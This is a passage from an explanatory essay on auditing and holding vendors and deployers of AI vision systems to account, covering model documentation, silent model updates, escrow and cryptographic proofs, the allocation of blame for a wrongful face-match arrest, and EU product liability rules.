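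Black-box access is enough, as Shen argues, for a hospital that wants to know the error rate on its own patients and has their X-rays. Casper and colleagues are right that an auditor needs more access to look for faults nobody has named, or to find out where a fault came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. Neither a clean test record nor an explanation from the audited party can rule out concealment by itself.

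### Model cards and data documentation

Most buyers rely on documents, chiefly the model card, to learn about a model's origins. A similar document for datasets, called a datasheet or data card, covers why the data were collected, what they contain and what they are suitable for.

Suppose a vendor states in the model card for its pneumonia classifier that the training X-rays came from adults at three hospitals, that the model catches 92% of cases overall but only 65% on X-rays from portable machines, and that nobody has tested it on children. A hospital that read the card would know, without testing anything itself, not to rely on the model for children or for X-rays from portable machines.

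Few cards are this informative. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of all models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Only 37.8% of the evaluation sections described the test data, or about 6% of all cards. The reported results were usually averages over the whole test set, which wouldn't show a systematic failure. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but fewer than half had an evaluation section.

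More models have cards now, but many of the cards are short. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models in 2025, with a median length of 238 words. Their quality is harder to judge. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected data cards and the model cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models in October 2023. It found that most cards of both kinds were incomplete and that some model cards were lightly edited copies of others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, uses to avoid in roughly 60%, and information on interpretability in fewer than 20%. A sample of 100 cards across different types and sizes of model can't show that ordinary cards have improved since 2022.

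Liang and colleagues had an AI researcher at Hugging Face write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not having one. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But a card can include only what somebody already knows, so even a better card can't give errors by age group if the vendor never measured them.

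Commercial medical products are also documented unevenly. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 of them on the information available about intended use, development, ethics, testing and deployment. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum. The researchers could find out what the inputs and outputs were for all 14 products, but where the training data came from for only five, and who labelled the data and how for only three.

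The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Only 46.7% of the summaries gave the size of the test sample, 8.7% reported an assessment of bias and 4.5% described the patients' demographics. The median sample size, where given, was 300. A sample of that size would include about 15 people from a group that makes up one in 20 patients. Even if the device made no errors on these 15, its true error rate for the group could be as high as 18%.

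Hospitals also learn little from the tests about how a device performs in practice. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed 717 radiology devices. Vendors had tested 29% of them clinically, 8% together with a human user and 5% prospectively (on cases collected after the test began). Only six devices had undergone all three. The summaries vary in completeness, so some vendors may have done more testing than these figures suggest. For Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* recommends that the leaflet supplied with a product describe the patients in the training and test data, and break down performance by demographic group and, where feasible, by site.

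### When the model changes after the test

Test results apply to the version of the model that the tester ran, and cloud vision services can change within months. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. One service, which they didn't identify, changed its top label for 16.19% of the images in a set of 1,650 and for 5.85% in a set of 5,000. The vendors didn't clearly tell customers that this could happen. Where the top label stayed the same, its confidence score changed by less than one part in 10,000, which the researchers attributed to noise.

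Later studies measured whether such changes made the services better or worse. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) compared accuracy in 2020 and 2021 for 36 combinations of a commercial service and a dataset, including speech and text services. It changed by more than one percentage point in about a third of them. Chen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2022 Google's image-labelling service got 1% worse on one set of photographs and 3.7% better on another. Microsoft's service for recognising emotions in faces changed about 3% of its answers on one dataset, with almost no effect on accuracy. Similarly, a pneumonia classifier could change its answers on 30 of 1,000 X-rays, correcting 15 old errors and introducing 15 new ones. Its accuracy would be the same, but the hospital would no longer know which patients the model gets wrong.

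A change in the scale of the scores can do more damage than a change in labels. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the share of searches that returned a wrong person from 2.7% to 32.6%. An update that raised every score by 0.1 would have the same effect if the police kept their threshold at 0.8, even though it would not change the order of the candidates. Such changes of scale have happened in other fields. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues saw the average confidence of a Microsoft speech service rise by about 30% in a year while its accuracy fell.

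*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) concludes that an audit of a model on a provider's servers can go out of date without anyone noticing. The evidence comes from four language models, which Facchini asked in September 2025 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the four, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name and received the same prompts, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant under the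 strictest statistical correction. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable difference in the model's results.

The preference for elite universities appeared in every model Facchini tested at that stage, including the successors of the retired ones, but its size varied. The general finding of the 2025 audit was therefore still true in 2026, but its numbers no longer described the models in use. Facchini also read the providers' documentation and contracts. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could check whether providers kept their promise, they had given three months' notice instead of six.

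Facchini recommends that organisations repeat an audit when the model changes, not at fixed intervals, and that every response identify the model version that produced it. Cummaudo and colleagues had asked vision vendors for a version identifier seven years earlier. Facchini's argument would also apply to a commercial service that recognises emotions in faces, but not to a model whose weights the deployer holds. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's results still apply to the police's copy of Cognitec's software because that copy doesn't change by itself.

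Users of vision services can detect many changes cheaply, because an unchanged classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time. A hospital can store some X-rays with their outputs and resubmit them every week. If an update changes a share c of all labels, the chance that n randomly chosen X-rays reveal no change is

(1 − c)ⁿ

For c = 3% and n = 100, this is just under 5%. The hospital doesn't need to know the right diagnoses, since it only compares old outputs with new ones. A random set could miss an update that affects only X-rays from portable machines, so the hospital should include plenty of those. If any outputs have changed, the hospital has to repeat the test with known diagnoses to find out whether the new version is worse.

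### Checking a model without full disclosure

Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. A competitor with the weights could copy a product that took years to develop. According to *Auditing AI*, details of the training procedure are likely to reveal the most trade secrets, and small companies risk the most by publishing a model's design because their models are easier to imitate. The training data may include photographs of patients or suspects who never agreed to publication. Even with only black-box access, someone who can make unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model, so Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries.

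An argument for withholding source code doesn't necessarily justify withholding weights or training data. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for error rates, because the code for running a network contains nothing the network has learned, but auditors may still need the weights or training data to find the cause of an error.

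In a supervised inspection, auditors examine the model without taking it away. They might send their own analysis programs to the vendor's servers and get back only the results. The vendor can supply a mock model and mock data so that auditors can develop their programs before running them on the real ones. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights reveals little, but certain combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model. They propose letting vendors object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

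Auditors can also work at the vendor's premises, which gives them more freedom but requires staff time and travel. Nuclear inspections are done on site by more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors have long handled confidential records under non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that AI auditors under similar rules would pose no greater risk than the vendor's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. In a dispute about a police face search, supervised access to the training data would probably be more useful than access to the weights, because nobody can yet tell from the weights why one group has more false matches.

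Under escrow, the vendor deposits a copy of each version of a model with an independent party, who releases it or runs it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Investigators could then submit a patient's X-ray to the version that misread it, even if the vendor retired that version months ago. Storage costs little, as a model with 86 million weights at four bytes each takes up 344 megabytes. Checking that each deposit is complete costs more, because someone has to run it on test images and compare the results with those from the live service. The deposit has to include the threshold and the software that prepares the images, because both affect the outcome. Escrow also creates another copy that someone could steal. Facchini notes that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but a copy that stays with the vendor doesn't give outsiders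 the same assurance as escrow.

Cryptography can establish which version produced an output. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. If the National Physical Laboratory published the hash of the software it tested, the police could calculate the hash of their own copy in seconds and confirm that the software is identical. A cloud customer has no copy to check, so the vendor would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each output. The proof is a string of data that lets the customer's computer verify that the fingerprinted network produced this score from this image, without revealing the weights.

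In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang took 88.3 seconds to produce such a proof for one image, using a convolutional network with 15 million weights. The proof was 341 kilobytes and took 59 milliseconds to check. At that speed, one machine would need four days to produce proofs for the 3,914 photographs in the laboratory's face search test, and about six months for the 180,000 templates in the gallery. With 100 machines, the gallery would take two days. The technique has since become faster. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but it is too slow to produce a proof for every scan in a busy hospital.

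A valid proof shows only that the vendor ran the network it had committed to. The network may still miss a third of the pneumonia cases in X-rays from portable machines. To find this out, the hospital has to supply X-rays from those machines and know which patients had pneumonia.

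## Accountability: whether answering for harm requires understanding the model

Suppose the police arrest man A because his custody photograph scored 0.71 against the still from the shop. He spends a night in a cell before his employer confirms that he was at work forty miles away at the time of the theft. Nobody can tell him what in the two images produced that score.

A may want three things: a truthful account of how this happened and on what grounds the police acted, someone to accept blame, and money for the night in the cell and the shift he missed. People call all three "accountability", but each can occur without the others. A chief constable can explain her predecessor's mistake to a committee. A haulage company may pay for a crash even though only its driver was at fault.

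### What each kind of accountability involves

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum. The forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun concludes that much of today's AI is not accountable, because people cannot question or sanction it. People or companies may still be accountable for it. For example, a court can question the vendor of a face-search program and the police, even though it can't usefully question the program itself.

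The forum might be A himself, his lawyer, a court, a regulator or a journalist. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that deciding who belongs in it can be difficult. If a system errs more often on one group, everyone in that group is at higher risk, but only some are harmed. When the police wrongly arrest a Black woman after a search with such a system, they might owe an explanation only to her, or to every Black woman in the database.

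Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused or contributed to it. They distinguish blame from liability, which concerns who must compensate the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often confuse responsibility with liability and so consider only who pays. According to its abstract, *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that blame and compensation require different information and that neither entails the other.

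### Four barriers that are older than deep learning

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it normal for people to suffer harm without anyone answering for it. She described four barriers to accountability and later, with Cooper and other colleagues, applied them to machine learning.

The best known barrier is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the person closest to the harm often didn't make the decision that mattered. The officer who arrested A didn't choose the training photographs, the match threshold or the shop's camera. A pretrained model adds another organisation's designers, engineers and testers to the people involved. Its vendor builds it for many purposes, while the downstream developer uses it for one. Cooper and colleagues think the vendor may be partly to blame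 for a bad fit if it never said which uses were suitable. They regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

Developers also excuse errors as bugs, which everyone supposedly has to expect from software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good model is sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour-detection system that is 94% accurate, so it is wrong about 600 times in 10,000 patients. If one of those 600 patients complains, the developer can reply that the system performs as promised. If accuracy later falls to 88%, the developer can call that a bug. But people decided that 94% was good enough to sell, and others decided to use the system without a second check.

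Blaming the computer is another barrier to accountability. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet can cause a death but cannot intend one. With machine learning, people can also blame chance. Models are usually trained on images in a random order, and Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order made a tumour-detection model perform surprisingly differently. A vendor can't predict which order will work best, but it can train several versions and compare them, so it still has to answer for the one it sells.

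Companies sometimes blame the user instead. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla's response to accidents with its Autopilot driving system. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) warn that keeping a person "in the loop" can leave the nearest operator with an unfair share of the blame when the whole system malfunctions. In A's case, that operator would be the officer who compared the two photographs and agreed they looked alike.

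People often check a machine's output badly, and organisations can know this in advance. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose system was 75% accurate. A police force that relies on a busy officer's quick comparison therefore shares the blame when the officer misses a mistake.

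The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong rights over their products but deny responsibility for the harm those products cause. According to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), cloud services strengthen the companies' position further. The vendor can change or withdraw the service at any time, and its terms disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it.

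Nissenbaum was writing about software that programmers could read line by line. If engineers could read a face-recognition network just as easily, different people would still be responsible for the camera, the training photographs and the threshold, and the vendor could still disclaim responsibility in its contract. Being able to read the network would mainly make it harder to blame bugs or chance for harm.

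### Where each party's view ends

Cobbe and colleagues also introduced the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see who is involved or what they do. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that.

One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that a company sells to universities and that runs on Amazon's face-recognition service. Suppose that this software repeatedly fails to recognise a student with dark skin and reports her as absent (the details are invented). The university knows the monitoring company and possibly Amazon, but not who collected or labelled the training photographs. Amazon knows the monitoring company, but may not know that students sit the exam in dim bedrooms or that three reports lead to a disciplinary hearing. The student may know only of the university.

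Assessing the risk in advance requires knowing both how often the service fails on dark faces in dim light and how a failure affects a student. Amazon could measure the failure rate if it knew that students use the service in their bedrooms, and the university knows about the hearings that can follow a failure. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can assess the risk reliably, and they doubt that rules based on risk assessment suit such supply chains.

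Their doubt seems too strong for cases where the parties can pool what they know. The National Physical Laboratory measured how Cognitec's software performs on custody photographs without knowing anything about its training. But someone first has to realise that the parties belong to the same chain. Model cards help little with that, because each card describes one model, not the links between companies. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data move between companies and requiring vendors to find out who their customers are and what those customers intend to do, as is common in finance.

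### The argument from opacity

A vendor and a police force that know each other well still face an objection that starts from the network itself:

1. Holding someone to account for a system's mistake requires knowing why the system made it.
2. For deep vision models, nobody knows this.
3. The deployer knows even less about the model than the vendor does.
4. So nobody can hold either of them to account.

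*No One to Blame* (2026) comes close to the first two steps. It describes how opacity keeps people from understanding how a system reaches its decisions, but it also lists other obstacles, such as gaps in regulation and companies that use disclaimers to deflect blame.

If steps 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion follows without step 3. Step 3 matters only if step 2 is partly wrong, because a vendor with the weights and training data might then find a cause that the police could not.

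Someone who asks why the software matched A may want to know which computation in the network produced the 0.71, what in the training or design made such a mistake likely, or whose decisions allowed the mistake to put A in a cell. Nobody has a useful answer about the computation. Investigators can sometimes find a cause in the training or design, and they can usually find the decisions in emails, test reports and software settings. The argument therefore works only if holding someone to account always requires explaining the computation.

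### What compensation and blame require

Compensation requires the least understanding of the model. A has to show that the match was wrong, that it led to his arrest and that he lost something as a result. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to. Under this rule, the party in the best position to prevent the harm pays even if nobody proves it was at fault. A strict rule works just as well for an opaque system as for a transparent one, though people may prefer a rule that requires proof of fault.

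Blame requires a cause and a fault, but people can establish both without explaining the model's computation. Buijsman discusses the philosopher A. J. London's point that doctors have often used effective treatments without a theory of why they work. People can also know that a treatment is harmful without knowing why. If a company's trials establish that its drug causes heart attacks, and the company is at fault for hiding the results, people will rightly blame it even if no scientist knows how the drug affects the heart.

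In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and generative AI, the participants had to consider four factors for each party in a trial:

- whether the party contributed to the harm
- whether it did so intentionally
- whether it should have prevented the harm, because of its role, a promise or an earlier warning
- whether it could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort

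None of these requires knowing how the AI system arrived at its output, but opacity does affect what a party could have prevented. If engineers could read a network, they might find a fault by inspecting it, and a vendor that didn't look would be to blame. They mostly can't, so even a careful vendor misses some faults and is less to blame for them. This excuse is weak if the vendor chose an opaque model over a readable one that performed as well, but nobody has such a readable model for face recognition.

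*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues more confidently that someone is always answerable. People choose what a system learns to optimise, who will encounter it and under what conditions, so the paper assigns responsibility according to these choices. This helps A's lawyer decide whom to question, but it is less helpful for finding fault, because the software may match the wrong man even if the vendor chose a sensible objective and the police a sensible use.

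*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) warns that focusing on models can obscure parts of the process that matter more for accountability. An investigator who spends months analysing the weights may never ask for the log that shows who changed the threshold.

### Reasons for the person affected

Giving an account is harder to separate from understanding the model. Buijsman argues that people need reasons for important decisions about them, however accurate the system is. Someone who accepts all the facts behind a decision can still dispute the reasoning, but only if somebody can say what it was. A list of the data used and an error rate don't provide that reasoning. Buijsman also draws on philosophers who argue that people need reasons to plan their lives and to check those who have power over them. Even a system that produced the best possible outcomes could leave these needs unmet.

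An applicant whose passport photograph fails an automatic check needs a reason, such as that her face is too small in the picture. A, however, would gain little from disputing how the software assessed his jaw. He wants to show that a score of 0.71 is weak evidence, and for that he needs to know how often the software gives such scores to the wrong person. Error rates therefore matter more for contesting a face match than Buijsman's general argument suggests.

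Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the decision, not the model, and so doesn't conclude that organisations should stop using opaque models. In one breast-screening procedure that Buijsman describes, a radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, and the hospital does further tests if either flags it. The doctors base the diagnosis on those tests, which they can explain to the patient. Buijsman advises against using systems whose output is almost the same as the final decision, with a person left only to check it.

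By this standard, the police may use a face search to find a name, but they need other grounds for an arrest, such as stolen goods in A's flat. The software picked A from a million photographs because his face resembles the thief's. A shop assistant who then picks him out of a line-up may be reacting to the same resemblance, so her identification may add very little to the match. The police could still cite both in their explanation as if they were independent reasons.

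### What the vendor and the police each know

Step 2 of the argument, that nobody knows why a deep vision model errs, is too sweeping. Buijsman concedes that people can diagnose some mistakes from their pattern. For example, Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the moon's shape and colour explain the error. *Accountability Attribution* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more general problem of tracing a model's behaviour back to its training. Many subtle mistakes still have no known cause. Even a known cause, such as too few training photographs taken from above, explains why a kind of mistake is common but not why A in particular scored 0.71.

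Step 3 is true only of the model. The police know less than the vendor about the network and the training photographs, but more about the camera, the threshold in use, what the officers did with the match, and whether A turned out to be the thief. Each can account for its own part without knowing everything about the other's.

Ignorance may also be a fault. If the police could have asked the vendor for error rates on images from ceiling cameras but never did, not knowing those rates doesn't excuse them.

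### One false match in three versions

Comparing different histories of the same false match makes it clearer how little the model's computation matters, and where it does matter. In every version, A's photograph scores 0.71, an officer glances at the two pictures and agrees that they look alike, and the police arrest A. The details are invented, and the percentages are false positive identification rates.

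| | Hidden defect | Lowered threshold | Undetectable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's test results | 11% for ceiling cameras, 1% for other images | 1% at a threshold of 0.75, 6% at 0.64 | 1% for every kind of image tested |
| What the vendor told the police | An average of 2% | Both results | All results |
| Recommended threshold | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Threshold in use | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

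In the case of the hidden defect, the 2% average is correct because only a tenth of the vendor's test images came from ceiling cameras, but it seriously misleads a police force that gets most of its images from shops. The vendor knew about the defect, should have disclosed it and could have done so in one sentence. Its test report and correspondence with the police are enough to prove this, even if no engineer ever learns why the network confuses faces seen from above.

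It is less certain that the defect caused this particular match. Without the defect, the software would still have returned a wrong person in 1% of such searches, instead of 11%. If the defect only added false matches to those that would have happened anyway, it caused ten out of every eleven, so the chance that it led to A's arrest is about 91%. Understanding the network better might settle whether it did, but 91% is high enough to blame the vendor.

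In the case of the lowered threshold, the cause is certain, because comparing the highest match score with 0.75 shows that the software would have returned nobody at that setting. Whether the police were at fault depends on why they lowered the threshold and how they handled the results. British police chiefs, for instance, went back to a lower threshold after forces complained about losing leads. A low threshold might be reasonable in a murder inquiry where detectives check every candidate thoroughly, but it is much harder to defend for a shop theft when the only check is a glance at two photographs. The vendor might share the blame if it knew that its customers routinely ignored the recommended setting and did not warn them.

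In the version with the undetectable fault, the vendor tested every group of people and every kind of camera that anyone had thought of. The still contained a reflection from the shop's glass counter, which happened to raise its score with A's photograph to 0.71. An engineer can edit out the reflection and rerun the search once somebody suspects it, but nobody had a reason to try this before the arrest.

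Nobody is to blame for that fault, but both parties knew the error rate. If the force runs 10,000 searches a year for people who aren't in the database, a 1% error rate means about 100 wrong candidates. The police couldn't have known that A would be one of them, or why, but they knew some people would be wrongly matched. So they should have required more than a glance before an arrest, and they are to blame if they didn't. The same is true of the other two versions.

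Suppose instead that the officers had looked for independent evidence and, by bad luck, it also pointed to A. His night in a cell would then have been nobody's fault. The argument from opacity is right about blame in this case, but the police can still tell A what they did and what evidence they relied on, and someone can still compensate him.

Who that should be is open to dispute. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability partly because it motivates companies to take extraordinary care. That reason is weaker here because more careful testing wouldn't have revealed the reflection, although the prospect of paying might lead the police to run fewer searches for minor crimes. Fairness is another reason, since the police and the vendor benefit from the searches, while A got no benefit and spent a night in a cell.

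### When both parties are at fault

Two of these histories can be true at once, in which case the vendor and the police will each blame the other for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) adds that AI supply chains lack the modularity that makes failures easy to isolate in other industries. Dividing the fault seems to require locating the cause, so the argument from opacity may succeed here.

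Suppose a vendor conceals that its software does worse on Black women, and the police lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the British police software can illustrate this case, though nobody has shown that its vendor concealed anything. The laboratory's rates for white women stand in for the rates that sound software would have for Black women. The table gives wrong matches per 1,000 searches.

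| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound software | 1 | 149 |
| Defective software | 99 | 716 |

Together, the defect and the lower threshold add 715 wrong matches. The defect alone would have added 98 and the lower threshold alone 148, so the other 469 occur only when the two are combined. The police could argue that the vendor is responsible for 567, because the lower threshold would have added only 148 with sound software. The vendor could argue that the police are responsible for 617, because the defect would have added only 98 at the old threshold.

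Both calculations are correct. One way to settle the matter is to average them, which assigns 332.5 of the wrong matches (about 47%) to the vendor and 382.5 (about 53%) to the police. A judge might prefer to give more weight to the vendor's dishonesty. Examining the network's internals wouldn't help with this choice, because the disagreement is about fairness.

The least certain number in the table is the performance of sound software, because it is based on the rates for white women, which may differ from what better training would achieve for Black women. Only retraining the model would show whether they do, and an outside expert with the training data and enough computing power could do that as well as the vendor. An expert can therefore often locate the cause well enough to divide the fault, but only if the vendor cooperates or is ordered to, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle in such a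 dispute than the model's complexity.

### After the mistake comes to light

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm: recourse, repair, reparation and prevention. For A, recourse means that the police release him, repair means that they correct his record, and reparation means that someone compensates him. All three are possible without knowing why the software chose him.

Preventing the next wrongful arrest depends more on knowing the cause. The police can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss some correct matches. If the vendor knows that reflections caused the error, it can add images with reflections to its training and test sets and keep the threshold as it is.

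The discovery also changes which errors the vendor can excuse. Cooper and colleagues observe that better tools and stricter norms can turn an error that people once accepted as inevitable into negligence. After A's arrest, a test for reflections exists. If the vendor hears about the case and keeps selling the same software without a warning, the next person jailed because of a reflection is the victim of a defect the vendor concealed. But the vendor will hear about the case only if the police record that the match was wrong and pass this on.

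## Liability: what law and contract ask of vendor and deployer

Man A wants compensation for his night in the cell and the shift he missed. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Whether the vendor or the police are liable to A depends on what he has to prove and who holds the documents he needs. A patient whose pneumonia a classifier missed faces the same questions, but her position is stronger in Europe because the new product rules cover injuries but rarely arrests.

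### What a claimant has to prove

Under fault-based liability, people pay only for harm they caused by doing something wrong. The most common form is negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than it should have been, and that this caused her harm. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it was careful. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that under Europe's strict liability rules for products, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

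Suppose a classifier misses 35% of pneumonia cases on X-rays from portable machines and 5% on all others. It misses a patient's pneumonia on a portable X-ray, the hospital sends her home, and her lungs are permanently damaged. To win a negligence claim against the vendor, she has to prove that it knew about the 35% miss rate, or would have known if it had tested properly, and should have fixed the model or warned the hospital. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter what the vendor knew, but she has to show that patients were entitled to expect a model that misses fewer cases.

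She doesn't have to explain the network's activations under either rule, but opacity can still weaken her case. In negligence, the vendor can use it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study mainly about AI agents, cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That view is too generous to vendors of tested vision models. Negligence law usually asks whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and a vendor that knows how often its software returns the wrong person can foresee wrongful arrests. The vendor's argument is stronger for a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, such as the reflection that raised A's score.

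Under strict liability, the hard part becomes proving that the model is defective. One missed pneumonia doesn't prove this, since every model misses some. The patient has to compare the model's error rate with a baseline, such as the vendor's promises or the rate on other machines.

She also has to prove that the defect caused her own harm. If a sound model would miss a share r₀ of such cases, the defective one misses r₁, and the defect only adds misses, the chance that the defect caused a particular miss is

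P = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

With miss rates of 35% and 5%, P is 86%. English and American civil courts normally require more than 50%, which P exceeds only if r₁ is more than twice r₀. If the defect raised the miss rate from 5% to only 8%, P would be 38%. Every patient who sued might then lose, even though the defect caused three of every eight misses. An expert who could trace why the network missed each X-ray could identify those three, so the network's opacity can decide such cases. The patient must also show that prompt treatment would have saved her lungs.

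### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software as a product. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

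The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those caused by a component. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer agreed to include the component and it made the product defective. A patient harmed by defective pneumonia software could therefore claim full compensation from its developer or from the vendor of the pretrained network inside it. The developer is usually easier to hold liable. The vendor can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design, such as using a network trained on holiday photographs to read X-rays. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a network into a commercial product may still be liable for the network's faults.

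The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but gives her several ways around what she can't see or explain:

| Her difficulty | What the court can or must do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor holds the test results | Order disclosure | Her claim is plausible, and the request is necessary and proportionate |
| The vendor doesn't comply | Presume a defect | The evidence was relevant |
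| She can't measure the error rate, but the vendor broke a safety rule | Presume a defect | The rule is mandatory and protects against the damage she suffered |
| She has proved a defect but not that it caused her harm | Presume the causal link | The damage is typical of such a defect |
| The case is too complex to prove even after disclosure | Presume the defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and she shows that what she claims is likely |

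The defendant can rebut every presumption. Courts must take trade secrets into account and can order measures to keep them confidential, but a trade secret doesn't automatically justify refusing disclosure. Courts can also require the vendor to present its evidence in an understandable form. The German government's bill may go further by requiring defendants to compile documents that don't yet exist from data they control, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. A vendor that has recorded its model's errors on every X-ray might therefore have to break them down by X-ray machine.

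These rules could help the patient even if a sound model had only a 38% chance of catching her pneumonia. Once she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused the missed diagnosis, because that is the kind of damage one would expect from it. The vendor could reply that a sound model would probably have missed her case too, since the chance of a miss was 62%. The courts would have to decide whether that is enough to rebut the presumption.

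Vendors have another defence if nobody, not just the vendor, could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A vendor who overlooked portable machines can hardly use it, because anyone with X-rays and correct diagnoses could have found the problem. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions. A vendor who controls a model's updates also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect first appeared in an update.

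The vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a radiologist also missed the pneumonia. It has to compensate her first and can then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows one, so a dispute over how to divide the blame need not delay her payment.

But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A's night in the cell is not covered, so he could use the directive only if the arrest had left him with, say, a diagnosed anxiety disorder. Otherwise he has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Italy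 has since passed its own rules. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer.

The new directive applies to products that a company first places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the text in May 2026 to include products launched on 9 December, but many summaries still give the date as "after 9 December". Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new directive, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

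Each member state had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into its own law. Mondaq found that by June only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland still had no published draft, although the responsible ministry expected to meet the deadline. A delay matters to claimants because a directive binds states, and people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

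### What the AI Act requires before anyone is harmed

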